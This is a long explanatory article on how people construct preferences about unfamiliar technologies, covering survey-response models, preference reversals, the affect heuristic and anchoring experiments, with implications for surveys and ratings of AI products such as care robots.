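# How people form preferences about unfamiliar technologies, and what this means for surveys and simulated tests of AI products

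## What it means to build a preference while answering a question

A preference is an evaluation that ranks one thing above another. For example, a person might like tea more than coffee, be willing to pay more for one phone than for another, or think a new machine would do more good than harm. Surveys collect stated preferences, which are what people say they like, would choose or would pay, rather than what they do. Asking works well enough for tea, but it is harder with a technology that most respondents have never encountered, because many of them form an opinion in the few seconds between the question and their reply. Psychologists call this a constructed preference, which is an evaluation that a person puts together while answering, using whatever comes to mind or appears in the question. The idea came from gambling experiments in the late 1960s and 1970s, and is now relevant to how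 companies and governments ask the public about artificial intelligence (AI).

*How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025) reports a late-2024 survey of 3,513 UK residents about eight uses of AI. One was robotic care assistants, which do physical tasks in hospitals and nursing homes. Only 24% of respondents had heard of them, yet 55% rated them beneficial. Even if all of the 24% rated them beneficial, the remaining 31 percentage points must come from people who first heard of them during the survey. The same subtraction gives at least 29 points for AI that assesses welfare claims (18% had heard of it, 47% rated it beneficial) and at least 11 points for mental health chatbots (25% and 36%).

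Everyone answered every question, even about uses that were new to them, because the institute wanted to keep its samples large. They did have a definition of AI to draw on, which they read before reporting their awareness of each use, the benefits they saw and their concerns, according to *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* by NatCen, which ran the fieldwork.

A respondent who says she has never heard of robotic care assistants is asked how beneficial they are. On the recall account, she already has a relevant evaluation in memory, perhaps of robots or of machines in hospitals, and reports it. On the construction account, she forms an evaluation only when she needs one, from the description in front of her and a few passing thoughts. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, illustrates the difference with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls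 the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". The respondent could tick the same box under either account, so a single answer cannot show which is right about her.

### Four steps from question to answer

Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide answering a question into four steps. The respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, combines them into a judgement, and fits the judgement to one of the available answers. Roger Tourangeau had described these steps earlier, in one of the *Background Papers* by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues. He pointed out that even a factual question can go wrong at each step. When an interviewer asks about visits to the doctor in the past two weeks, people may misread the period,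 merge two similar visits in memory, misdate a visit they do remember, or leave out an embarrassing one. Not everyone goes through the steps in order, and some respondents pick an answer before the interviewer has finished the question.

Unfamiliar technologies cause problems from the first step of answering, which is understanding the question. The name of a familiar subject may be enough to bring the right attitude to mind, but a respondent asked about an unfamiliar one has to search for something it resembles, and people find different things. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, 29% named chatbots as the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI, while 8% named robots or science fiction, including films like "The Terminator". A respondent who thinks of the Terminator will picture a rather different care assistant from one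 who thinks of ChatGPT.

Tourangeau and Rasinski tested how much people rely on the surrounding questions to interpret an unfamiliar one. They asked about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before the US Congress. Some respondents answered a block of questions about inflation immediately beforehand, others answered the same questions scattered through the questionnaire, and a third group answered only neutral questions. Support for the bill was 27.5% after the block, 8.8% with the scattered questions and 12.5% with the neutral ones. Apparently some people who had just been thinking about inflation supported the bill because they took it for an anti-inflation measure. Most respondents in every group said "don't know", so the effect concerns only the minority who gave an opinion.

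Next, respondents retrieve only some of what they believe about the subject. Tourangeau and Rasinski compare this to drawing a sample that over-represents whatever is easiest to recall. A nurse who has worked beside a care robot for a year can draw on her experiences of it, while a respondent who has never seen one has only the text of the question and related memories, such as a film, a news item about staff shortages or her grandmother's nursing home.

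The respondent then has to decide how much each of these thoughts counts. Tourangeau and Rasinski borrow a model from the psychologist Norman Anderson, in which a person places each belief on a scale, gives it a weight and combines them, for instance by averaging. Suppose she thinks of overworked nurses, a reason to favour the robot (+3), and of lonely patients, a reason to oppose it (−2). With equal weights the average is +0.5, mildly favourable. If an earlier question about loneliness leads her to count the second thought twice, the average becomes (3 − 4)/3, or about −0.3, and she is mildly opposed, even though her beliefs are the same. Counting one thought twice would also slightly shift the average of a person with twenty relevant experiences, but it would rarely change the sign.

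Even after settling on a judgement, a respondent has to fit it to the response scale. In a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans about AI shopping agents, 42% said they were "very or somewhat likely" to let AI make purchases for them. Only about 12% of both men and women chose "very likely", so most of the 42% chose "somewhat likely". Someone who has never let software buy things for her has no past behaviour to help her choose between "somewhat likely" and "not very likely". Respondents may also edit their answers at this stage to match what they said earlier or to make a good impression.

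People with well-formed attitudes can skip much of this work because they remember a summary of their view ("I'm against it") and report that. People who know and care little may rely almost entirely on superficial cues. Tourangeau and Rasinski expect people to construct at least part of most answers, even on familiar subjects, since a question rarely matches a stored opinion exactly. When the subject is new, people have to construct more of the answer on the spot.

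### The bets that people priced one way and chose another

The evidence that made construction a serious idea came from a setting without this kind of novelty, where participants knew every payoff and probability. That evidence concerns procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking about preferences produce the same ranking. Physical measurement meets this requirement. For example, the heavier of two objects on a pan balance is also the heavier on a sliding scale. Economic theories of choice assume that preferences meet it too, so a person who would choose one bet over another should also put a higher price on it.

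Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic tested this in the early 1970s, in one case on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Slovic gives a typical pair of bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

- the safer bet: 11 chances in 12 to win 12 chips, 1 chance in 12 to lose 24;
- the long shot: 2 chances in 12 to win 79 chips, 10 chances in 12 to lose 5.

The two bets have the same average value. The safer bet yields (11 × 12 − 1 × 24)/12 = 9 chips, and the long shot yields (2 × 79 − 10 × 5)/12 = 9 chips. Gamblers split about evenly when they had to choose between the bets, but about 88% asked more for the long shot when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put the higher price on the long shot, a pattern called a preference reversal.

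People who build a preference while answering a question can give conflicting answers to different questions, and this can cost them money. Suppose a gambler prefers the safer of two bets but values it at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. An experimenter sells him the long shot for 12, lets him swap it for the safer bet, and buys the safer bet back for 8. The gambler has lost 4 chips without playing either bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that some participants kept to their answers even when this made them what economists call a money pump.

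Slovic argues that pricing and choosing give different results because people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it down for the odds, usually not far enough, so the 79 chips raise the price. People who choose pay more attention to the probability of winning. Slovic and two colleagues tested the part about prices by replacing the money prizes with things like a cinema pass or a dinner for two, which don't come with a stated price. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%, a large drop, but the ones that remained can't be explained by prize and price both being in money.

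Economists tried hard to eliminate the effect. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the research, including that the experimenters had been psychologists, and ran new experiments with special incentives and with economists in charge, but the reversals persisted. People's preferences still might be circular, in which case the prices and the choices could both be accurate. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this by adding a sum of cash that lay between a participant's two prices and asking her to choose between the cash and each bet. A participant who had priced the long shot above that sum but then chose the cash over it had overpriced the long shot by her own standard. Circular preferences explained only 10% of the reversals. The other 90% violated procedure invariance, mostly because people had overpriced the long shot.

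If two fair methods of asking rank the same options differently, it is hard to say which ranking reflects what the person "really" prefers. Slovic concluded that when decisions are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, people build their preferences as they answer rather than reading them off a "master list", and that the method of asking affects the preferences they build. He also cites an experiment closer to ordinary survey work, in which people compared cleaner air with an upgraded computer, and 41% chose the air but put the higher money value on the computer.

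Two later teams of researchers, however, eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets where traders made repeated choices, received feedback and faced harsh penalties for inconsistency. The traders may have learned to be consistent, or they may have discovered what they had wanted all along, as defenders of pre-existing preferences would say. A respondent who rates a care robot once, with no feedback or penalty, has no chance to do either.

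### Four tests, and what can mimic construction

Nobody can watch an evaluation form, so researchers look for its traces. They ask whether an answer survives a change of wording, a change of order or method, a second asking, and contact with real behaviour. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose nearly the same checks for people who rate AI responses. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the practice of training a language model on such ratings.)

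These tests measure something slightly different from construction as defined above. In *Values and preferences*, Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011) write that "construction" can mean either that a preference changes with context or that a person calculates it at the time of choice. They argue that context influences almost every preference, and that calculation is a matter of degree. A person can calculate an answer on the spot without it changing with context. Few people remember the product of 17 and 24, but anyone who works it out carefully gets 408 every time. In the same way, a respondent might form her view of care robots afresh at each interview and always reach the same one. She would pass every test, and her answer would be usable. Passing therefore shows that an answer is stable, but not that the person had it before the question.

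The easiest test to run is a change of wording, usually in a split-ballot experiment, which gives different versions of a question to random parts of the sample. With a large sample, chance errors affect all the versions about equally, so a clear gap between them needs another explanation. People may be building their preferences as they answer, or the question may be vague and the versions may lead them to picture different things. When Tourangeau and Rasinski repeated their experiment with a different unfamiliar issue, wording that made the issue clear removed the effect of the preceding questions. At least part of what looked like opinions forming under the influence of inflation was people guessing what the question meant.

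Effects of question order and method are stronger evidence that people build preferences as they answer when the options are fully described, as in the casino, because vague descriptions cannot explain them. But question order also affects the answers of people with strong views. In American surveys, fewer respondents support legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children if they are first asked about abortion when the baby has a serious defect. The first case probably gives them a standard against which the second looks less compelling, so the shift is a poor reason to conclude that Americans have no stored opinions about abortion. The shift may even last if the first question reminds respondents of a principle that they keep applying.

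Researchers can ask the same people a question twice and calculate a retest correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of answers agree (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none). A low correlation can have several causes. If half of the variation in answers comes from slips and careless ticks, the correlation will be about 0.5 even if nobody's opinion has changed. Learning also lowers it. For example, a woman whose father enters a nursing home between two interviews may change her mind about care robots for good reasons. Learning can often be detected because people who had the same experience tend to change their answers in the same direction. Random error and opinions formed from momentary cues both scatter answers in all directions, so researchers cannot distinguish between them using a retest alone.

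In the data that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, one rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. They take this as a sign that there was no preference to measure, though inattention would also explain it. They reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, which weakens that explanation for the data as a whole without ruling it out in this case. They also point out that repeating a question won't expose a rater who always misreads "helpful" as "informative", because that rater's answers will be consistent.

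Revealed preferences are what people's actual choices imply they value. When these differ from what people said they wanted, they did not necessarily make up their answers on the spot. Someone may sincerely want a product but find it too expensive, or learn from a week's use that it is not what she had imagined. For robotic care assistants, comparing what people say with what they choose is mostly impossible. The Ada Lovelace Institute counted these assistants among the uses of AI that were not yet part of people's everyday experience, and patients in hospitals and nursing homes seldom decide whether to buy the machine.

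## Theories of how people evaluate something new

A respondent who has never encountered a care robot has no existing opinion of one, so she has to base her answer on other things she knows or feels, or on the question itself. She might average the few thoughts that occur to her, report a general feeling, judge the robot as she would something familiar that it resembles, or compare it with the other options offered. She may do several of these in one answer, but each leads to different predictions about what would change that answer. Some researchers also doubt that she starts with so little, because her long-held tastes may largely determine how she will feel about the robot.

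### Averaging whatever comes to mind

In 1980 interviewers asked the same Americans twice, about six months apart, how hard the United States should try to get along with Russia and whether the government should cut services. Only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse had suggested that results like this occur because many people have no opinion and pick an answer almost at random to be polite. Other researchers replied that people do have stable attitudes, but that vague questions measure them badly.

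Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, reject both explanations and argue that most people are in two minds. They call any reason for favouring one side of an issue a consideration, and they make three assumptions:

- Most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues.
- People answer a question by averaging the considerations that are on their minds at that moment.
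- Chance partly decides which considerations those are, but ones that a person has thought about recently come up more often.

In May 1987, a teacher told an interviewer that the government should spend more because education was in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted spending cuts because government was too big, and did not mention education. Zaller and Feldman argue that the teacher held both beliefs all along, and a different one came to mind each time.

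The teacher took part in a survey that tested the theory. Interviewers asked 457 people about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans, and interviewed 360 of them again a month later. A random half answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds. The other half had to discuss the ideas in the question before answering, and about 75% of them voiced some conflict on each issue. People who voiced conflict were also more likely to change their answers. Among those who answered before explaining, people whose remarks all pointed the same way across both interviews repeated their answer 87% to 96% of the time, depending on the issue. People whose remarks split evenly repeated theirs 50% to 59% of the time, though there were only 7 to 11 such people per question.

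However, whether people seemed conflicted within a single interview hardly predicted whether their answers would change. Like the teacher, many people seem to have thought of one side of the issue in May and the other in June, without feeling torn on either day. A respondent can therefore sound quite sure about care robots and say the opposite a month later, and asking how sure she is may not reveal that her answer could change.

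In a rival account from psychology, people keep an overall judgment of a familiar subject, update it as they learn more, and forget the reasons for it. Zaller and Feldman reply that researchers had found such judgments about people but not about policies. The rival account is even less useful for a technology the respondent has never heard of, because she has not yet formed a judgment to update. She will also have few considerations to draw on. In the 1987 survey, the least politically aware people made an average of 2.3 separate remarks about government services, while the most aware made 4.7. When a subject is new to everyone, most people should be closer to the lower figure.

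### The sampling model in numbers

A small model with invented numbers shows why it matters how many thoughts a person draws on. Suppose each person has a long-run average view of care robots, and these averages have variance B across people. Each person's thoughts vary around her own average with variance W. Each time someone asks for her view, she draws k thoughts at random and reports their mean.

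Drawing thoughts at random adds variance W/k to the answers, so their total variance is B + W/k. Two answers from the same person share only her long-run average, so their covariance is B. The retest correlation is therefore B/(B + W/k). With B = 1 and W = 4, it is 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33 if everyone draws two thoughts and 1/(1 + 0.2) = 0.83 if everyone draws twenty.

Suppose a person's answer is the average of k thoughts, and the question adds another, such as a mention of lonely patients. If the added thought differs from her average by d, her answer moves by d/(k + 1). For d = 3, it moves by 1.0 if she had two thoughts of her own and by 0.14 if she had twenty.

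| Thoughts drawn (k) | Retest correlation | Shift from one added thought (d = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.14 |

Answers that are less stable over time should therefore also be more sensitive to framing. If people's answers about care robots barely correlate with their answers a month later, they probably also depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

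The model is only illustrative, because nobody has measured B, W or k for care robots and real thoughts are not independent draws. The teacher who began with education went on thinking about education, and five thoughts on one theme may make an answer no more stable than one or two unrelated thoughts would. The link between instability and framing also depends on people differing in k. If a more conflicted group, with W = 8, also draws two thoughts, its retest correlation drops to 0.20, but the added thought still moves its average answer by 1.0. On a yes-or-no question, the same shift would probably change more answers in this group, since conflicted people tend to be closer to the dividing line. This fits an experiment cited by Zaller and Feldman, in which earlier questions moved answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue they thought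 very important, but did not move other people's answers.

A retest with unchanged wording can also miss a framing effect completely. If the question adds the same thought to everyone's sample both times, it shifts the average answer in the same direction each time, and the correlation stays at 0.33.

One prediction of the theory failed. Making people think before they answer should raise k and so make their answers more stable, but the answers of people who had to discuss the questions first were no more stable. Among the least politically aware, the retest correlation for job guarantees was 0.68 with the ordinary procedure and 0.45 after discussion. Part of the gap may come from a design flaw. The ordinary version let people say they had no interest in the question, and 38% of the less aware gave no opinion, compared with 4% in the discussion version. The ordinary group's correlation therefore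 left out many of the people most likely to change their answers. But the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues had also found that people who give reasons for an attitude then report it less reliably, especially when they know little about its object. They suspect that reasons are easier to put into words than feelings, so the reasons crowd out the feelings. Asking respondents to list the pros and cons of care robots before rating them might therefore make the ratings less reliable.

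Framing affects opinion on some issues but not others. Zaller's *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (1990) found that new frames changed the pattern of support in two of four policy areas. Zaller later acknowledged that his broader theory, which is based on considerations, overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape.

### One feeling behind several answers

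Wilson's explanation assumes that feelings strongly influence ordinary answers. *The Affect Heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2002) makes this the centre of its theory. Affect is a sense, conscious or not, that something is good or bad. It comes quickly, as when someone reads the word "treasure" or "hate". People who rely on the affect heuristic consult this feeling instead of weighing advantages and drawbacks. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues) contrasts it with slower judgement based on logic and evidence, and describes a pool of good and bad associations that a person can consult all at once.

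The best-known evidence is that people who think a technology is very beneficial also tend to think it is safe. This is surprising because risky technologies that stay in use tend to bring large benefits, since people would otherwise give them up. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, propose that both ratings come from one feeling. When they had some participants answer under time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis, the inverse relation between the ratings became stronger. In a second experiment, they gave people information about only a technology's risks or only its benefits. People who read that a technology was riskier rated its benefits lower, and people who read that it was more beneficial rated its risks lower.

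*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment in two larger studies. Both again found a strong negative relation between risk and benefit ratings across three technologies. But contrary to the theory's prediction, telling people that the benefits were low did not make the risks seem higher.

Inference could explain some of this. Someone who reads that a machine is very safe may conclude that its makers are competent and so would have built something useful. But it is harder to see why time pressure would strengthen this reasoning, so that result favours the explanation based on feeling.

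The affect heuristic predicts that people's general feeling about an unfamiliar product will influence their answers to largely unrelated questions about it. For example, a picture of a smiling care robot should raise ratings of its usefulness and lower estimates of how often it drops patients, even though the picture doesn't show how well the robot grips. Separate questions about benefit, risk and trust may therefore all measure the same general feeling.

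The sampling model and the affect heuristic lead to different predictions about how stable people's answers are. Under the sampling model, a respondent with only two thoughts about care robots should give answers that vary from one survey to the next. The affect heuristic allows for quick judgments that are also stable, since a respondent who has long disliked machines that touch people could form her view of the robot in a second and form the same one a year later.

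### Borrowing from something familiar

A respondent has to decide what sort of thing a care robot is before she can have thoughts or feelings about it. A schema is a mental structure that organises what a person knows around a central idea and guides how she interprets new information. In Zaller and Feldman's example, a friend introduces the same woman as either "a professor" or "a mother of four", and each introduction brings different associations to mind and makes different traits stand out. The psychologist Abraham Tesser concluded that people have as many attitudes to an object as they have schemas for thinking about it.

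People have to understand a new object through a schema they already have for something else, and the object's name or description may determine which schema they use. If a survey describes the care robot as lifting equipment, respondents may think of a hospital hoist, which is dull, useful and under a nurse's control. If the survey calls it a companion, they may think of a pet or a paid carer and wonder whether it is kind. Placing the robot in a category brings in many assumptions, including ones nobody mentioned, such as that a hoist cannot listen to conversations. An analogy brings in fewer. Someone who thinks the robot will be to nurses what the autopilot is to pilots assumes that it will do routine work under supervision, but not that it will resemble an autopilot in other ways.

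Marketing researchers call something that fits no existing category a really new product. Buyers have no direct experience to judge it by.

Categorisation and the sampling model predict different patterns of change. In the sampling model, one extra thought barely moves a well-informed person's answer. A new category can move it much further, because it replaces the whole pool of thoughts she draws from. If her thoughts about hoists average +2 and her thoughts about paid carers average −1, relabelling the robot moves her answer by 3 points, however much she knows about hoists and whether she draws two thoughts or twenty. Under categorisation, answers should also stay fairly steady while the label stays the same and jump when it changes. Under the sampling model, answers based on only a few thoughts should drift from one interview to the next even when the label is the same.

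Zaller and Feldman suspected that, even on well-known issues, how people interpret a question matters more than whether they retrieve an existing opinion. One teacher they describe seems to have taken the same question to be about schools in May and about bureaucracy in June.

### Attributes that mean little on their own

Even people who know what kind of product they are judging may be unable to tell whether its features are good. In 1996 the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee asked people to imagine they were music students buying a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both would pay more for the torn one, on average about $27 against $19. When each person saw only one, the order reversed, and they offered about $20 for the torn dictionary and $24 for the intact one.

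Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. He used the term "evaluability" for how easily people can judge an attribute on its own. People give a hard-to-evaluate attribute little weight when they see one option alone, and more weight when they can compare it with a second option. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) connects this to feelings, since a number that doesn't feel good or bad to people cannot contribute much to their overall impression.

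Nearly every number describing a new product is, like the 10,000 entries, hard to judge on its own. Suppose one care robot gives patients the wrong medication reminder 2% of the time and has a flat voice, while another errs 5% of the time and sounds friendly. A respondent who reads about only one robot can judge its voice but doesn't know what error rate to expect, so the friendly robot should get higher ratings. A respondent who reads about both can see that the friendly robot makes more than twice as many mistakes. The difference between separate and side-by-side ratings should be smaller for a hospital pharmacist, who knows how often people and machines get medication wrong.

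It is not obvious which method gives the better answer. Comparing the robots makes people give weight to the error rate, which matters, but comparisons can also make people care about small differences they would never notice in use. A patient will normally live with only one robot and have no other to compare it with.

### Tastes that are older than the product

In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow* (2008), Itamar Simonson, a marketing professor at Stanford, accepts that context often influences choices. But he argues that much of the evidence that preferences are constructed shows only that people struggle with absolute values and trade-offs and rely on whatever comparison is available. In the dictionary experiment, a music student may firmly want a complete dictionary but not know that 10,000 entries is few. The result is therefore not necessarily evidence that people have no settled preference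 between completeness and good condition.

Simonson also proposes that people have inherent preferences, stable dispositions that exist before anything brings them out. His title refers to a pillow he unexpectedly liked, although he had been content with how he slept. Another of his examples is the Nintendo Wii, a games console with a motion-sensitive remote control. Many people may have been disposed to enjoy playing that way before the remote existed, even though they could not yet have preferred the remote itself.

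James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne, whose work Simonson was criticising, replied in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008). They argue that research on construction already recognises stable preferences, and that construction is compatible with stability because a person can construct the same preference repeatedly. They find the idea of an inherent preference unclear and prefer to study the conditions under which preferences become stable. They add that construction can affect how people experience a product as well as what they predict they will like. If so, even using the pillow would not show Simonson what his tastes are independent of context.

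The objection about clarity has some force, because a defender of inherent preferences can always explain someone's reaction to a new product afterwards by saying that the person did or did not have a disposition to like it. The theory is informative only if its defenders identify the disposition before the product appears.

Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, suggest that people have lasting dispositions toward broad qualities such as comfort, pleasure or speed, which they call meta-attributes, and that people construct preferences for particular features when they have to choose. Someone may always want a faster computer but work out how much a better processor is worth to her only when she is in the shop. A child who has never eaten chocolate can already have a disposition toward sweet food, which becomes apparent at the first taste. On this view, a survey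 respondent might have a stable wish for privacy but form her opinion of a robot with cameras only when asked, so questions about privacy in general should get more consistent answers than questions about the robot.

They also point out that some of the standard evidence that people construct their preferences depends on people having stable preferences. For instance, adding a clearly inferior version of one option to a menu makes the better version more popular, but only if people already agree which version is worse.

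To combine the two influences they use a formula that Amos Tversky and Simonson had published in 1993:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ g(x, S)

Here V is the value a person places on option x when it appears in the set of options S, v is the part of that value that does not depend on context, g is the effect of the context, and θ is the weight of that effect. Suppose v is 2 for the care robot and an unflattering comparison makes g −3. V is then 1.4 if θ is 0.2, but −1 if θ is 1. Kivetz and colleagues expect θ to vary with the person, the type of product and the setting. On this view, the dispute is about how large θ is, and it is plausibly large for a product nobody has used.

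They concede that it is currently hard to test whether a choice came from a disposition or from its context, even when a shopper makes the same choice every week.

### Finding a preference or acquiring one

If people have dispositions, they need some way to discover them. Charles Plott, one of the economists who had tried to make preference reversals disappear, proposed one in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His discovered preference hypothesis holds that people have coherent preferences but do not fully know them at first, so their early choices in an unfamiliar task contain errors and biases. With good incentives and enough practice, they come to make considered choices that reflect the preferences they already had. *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (Braga and Starmer, 2005) applies this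 idea to surveys that ask people to value things. Under the hypothesis, inconsistencies in the answers would be errors in what people state, and standard theories of preference could still hold.

Discovery can stop early, though. People who wrongly expect to like a product will discover their mistake when they try it, but those who wrongly expect to dislike it may never try it and so never find out.

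Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott uses psychology only to explain errors and treats rational choice as needing no explanation. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) recounts how Kahneman compared this with the study of vision. People overestimate distances in fog, and psychologists can learn from this mistake that people use blur to judge distance in clear weather too. Similarly, whatever distorts a first reaction to a care robot may also influence a reaction that looks sensible.

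Experimental support for Plott's hypothesis is mixed. The markets that eliminated preference reversals fit it, but Robert Sugden and three colleagues found that inconsistencies often persisted after repeated choices for real money. Some people may also choose differently on different occasions because they are indifferent between the options, in which case they have nothing to learn. *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025) considers this possibility.

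Kahneman thought that people sometimes trust one of their conflicting answers more than the other. In a 2015 email to Sugden, he described asking people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing one they had already paid for, and whether they would buy one after losing the same amount in cash. Those asked about the lost ticket first often said no, then changed to yes after considering the lost cash. Those asked about the cash first said yes to both. People seemed to regard the cash version as the better guide. But when they gave conflicting answers to a problem that described the same outcomes as either lives saved or lives lost, they were dumbfounded and could not say which answer was right. These were informal observations, and Sugden doubts that people's judgements about which answer is truer are independent of context. Still, a survey could show respondents both of their answers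 about a care robot and ask whether they prefer one.

Comparing separate markets is a better-controlled way to test why people's answers become more consistent with practice. Plott's explanation is that people discover their own preferences. *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets* (Tufano, 2008) compares this with the shaping hypothesis, in which people with vague preferences adopt a value from the prices they see. Either process could make the members of one market agree more over time. But if researchers assign people to markets at random, discovery should leave the averages of different markets about equal, while shaping can drive them apart. Tufano had students state the smallest payment they would accept to drink a mixture of vinegar and Lucozade, a sweet energy drink. Differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in bids in the first round and 57% in the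 sixth. Each market had settled on its own price, as the shaping hypothesis predicts, but another team that looked for this effect found no significant evidence of it.

Researchers also disagree about how long such influences last. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* reports that adding an inferior option changed how much weight people gave to different attributes, and that the change carried over to a later choice. But Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) describe constructed preferences as temporary in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*.

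To test these views on a product such as a care robot, researchers could measure people's general tastes before mentioning the robot, randomly assign them different first descriptions or prices, and ask them to value the robot before and after using it. If the groups' valuations converge and the initial tastes predict who ends up liking the robot, the result supports the view that people discover dispositions they already had. If the valuations stay apart and the initial tastes predict little, the first description or price shaped what people came to want. If the gap shrinks but doesn't close, the result would fit the view of Kivetz and colleagues.

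However, the conditions in which people use the robot can also affect their preferences. The groups' preferences could converge because everyone met the robot on the same ward with the same enthusiastic nurse. They could also continue to differ because patients who expected a cold machine experienced it as cold, a possibility Bettman, Luce and Payne raise. The researchers would have to vary the conditions of use as well as how the robot is introduced.

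## Laboratory experiments on valuing unfamiliar goods

In a laboratory, researchers can let people try something they have never bought, show them an arbitrary number, and test whether the number changes the price they put on the experience. Anchoring occurs when a number people have just seen pulls a later estimate or price toward it. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the result, and then asked for an exact figure. People who had seen higher numbers gave higher estimates. Some influence is understandable when people are guessing at a fact they do not know, but it is harder to see why a random number should change how much they want to be paid for something they have just experienced.

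### Prices for an unpleasant sound

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) first showed 55 business students six ordinary products, including a cordless keyboard, two bottles of wine and a box of Belgian chocolates. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, said whether they would buy each item at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. The students seemed to know which items they valued more, but not how much each item was worth to them.

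The students had a reason to answer carefully, because some of the purchases were real. The experimenters drew a random price, and if it was below the most a student had said she would pay, she bought the item at that price. Her answer determined whether she bought the item but not what she paid, so she had nothing to gain by overstating or understating her maximum. Economists call this the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure.

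Shoppers may be unsure how much they will enjoy a keyboard, or may guess at its shop price. The team therefore used a sound that isn't sold in shops, a high-pitched scream played over headphones. They played it for 30 seconds to 132 people, mostly students, in three groups. They asked one group whether, hypothetically, they would listen again in return for 10 cents, asked the second the same question with 50 cents, and asked the third no question. Everyone then stated the smallest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, three times for each length. The averages were 39.8 cents after the 10-cent question, 59.6 cents after the 50-cent question and 43.9 cents with no question. All three groups asked for more money for longer sounds, and the gap between the groups did not close over the nine rounds.

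Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness, in which an irrelevant number sets the general level of people's prices and people then adjust sensibly from that level. They explain it by proposing that people have a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact one. Suppose a woman might pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. If someone offers her the ordinary bottle for $25, she has no firm basis for deciding. If she says yes, she will then price the rare bottle above $25, because she has decided that a worse one is worth that much.

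Researchers tested the idea with longer sounds and payments ten times as large. Students who began with 100 seconds of noise wanted $3.78 to listen to it, and students who began with 600 seconds wanted $5.16, which is not much more for six times as much noise. Each group then priced the other lengths, adjusting from its own starting price. By the end, students who had worked upwards wanted $7.15 for 600 seconds, $1.99 more than students who had started at that length. Students who had worked downwards wanted only $2.01 for 100 seconds, $1.77 less than those who had started there.

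The same students also ranked the sound among other nuisances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or dropping an ice cream. Their rankings were almost uncorrelated with their anchors (−0.10). The anchor seems to have changed the price people put on their dislike of the sound, but not how much they disliked it.

When Ariely and colleagues had 44 students price three different sounds, the first offer the students saw had the most influence on their price for the last sound, even though it had come with a different one. The students saw a hypothetical offer before each sound. Some saw offers of 10, 50 and 90 cents, and others saw them in reverse, so both groups had seen all three numbers before pricing the last sound. Those who had started at 10 cents and just seen 90 wanted 45.3 cents for it, while those who had seen the reverse order wanted 63.1 cents. This is evidence against the objection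 that people took the number as a hint about what the experience was worth, because they should then have given a hint the same weight whenever it arrived.

An auction did not remove the anchor's effect either. Groups of six to eight students bid against each other for the chance to earn money by listening, and the experimenter wrote every bid on a board. Bids within a group became more similar, but they still differed between groups that had started with different anchors. Similarly, each of Tufano's markets for the vinegar drink settled on its own price.

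These results complicate a common check on survey answers, which is whether people would pay more for a better product. Suppose respondents say they would pay more for a care robot with a longer battery life, and more again for one that can also lift patients. Their answers look reasonable, but every price may depend on the first figure in the questionnaire. The follow-up paper *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005) argues that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad.

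### How far an anchor pulls

Researchers can express the strength of an anchor as an anchoring index:

index = (median answer at the high anchor − median answer at the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

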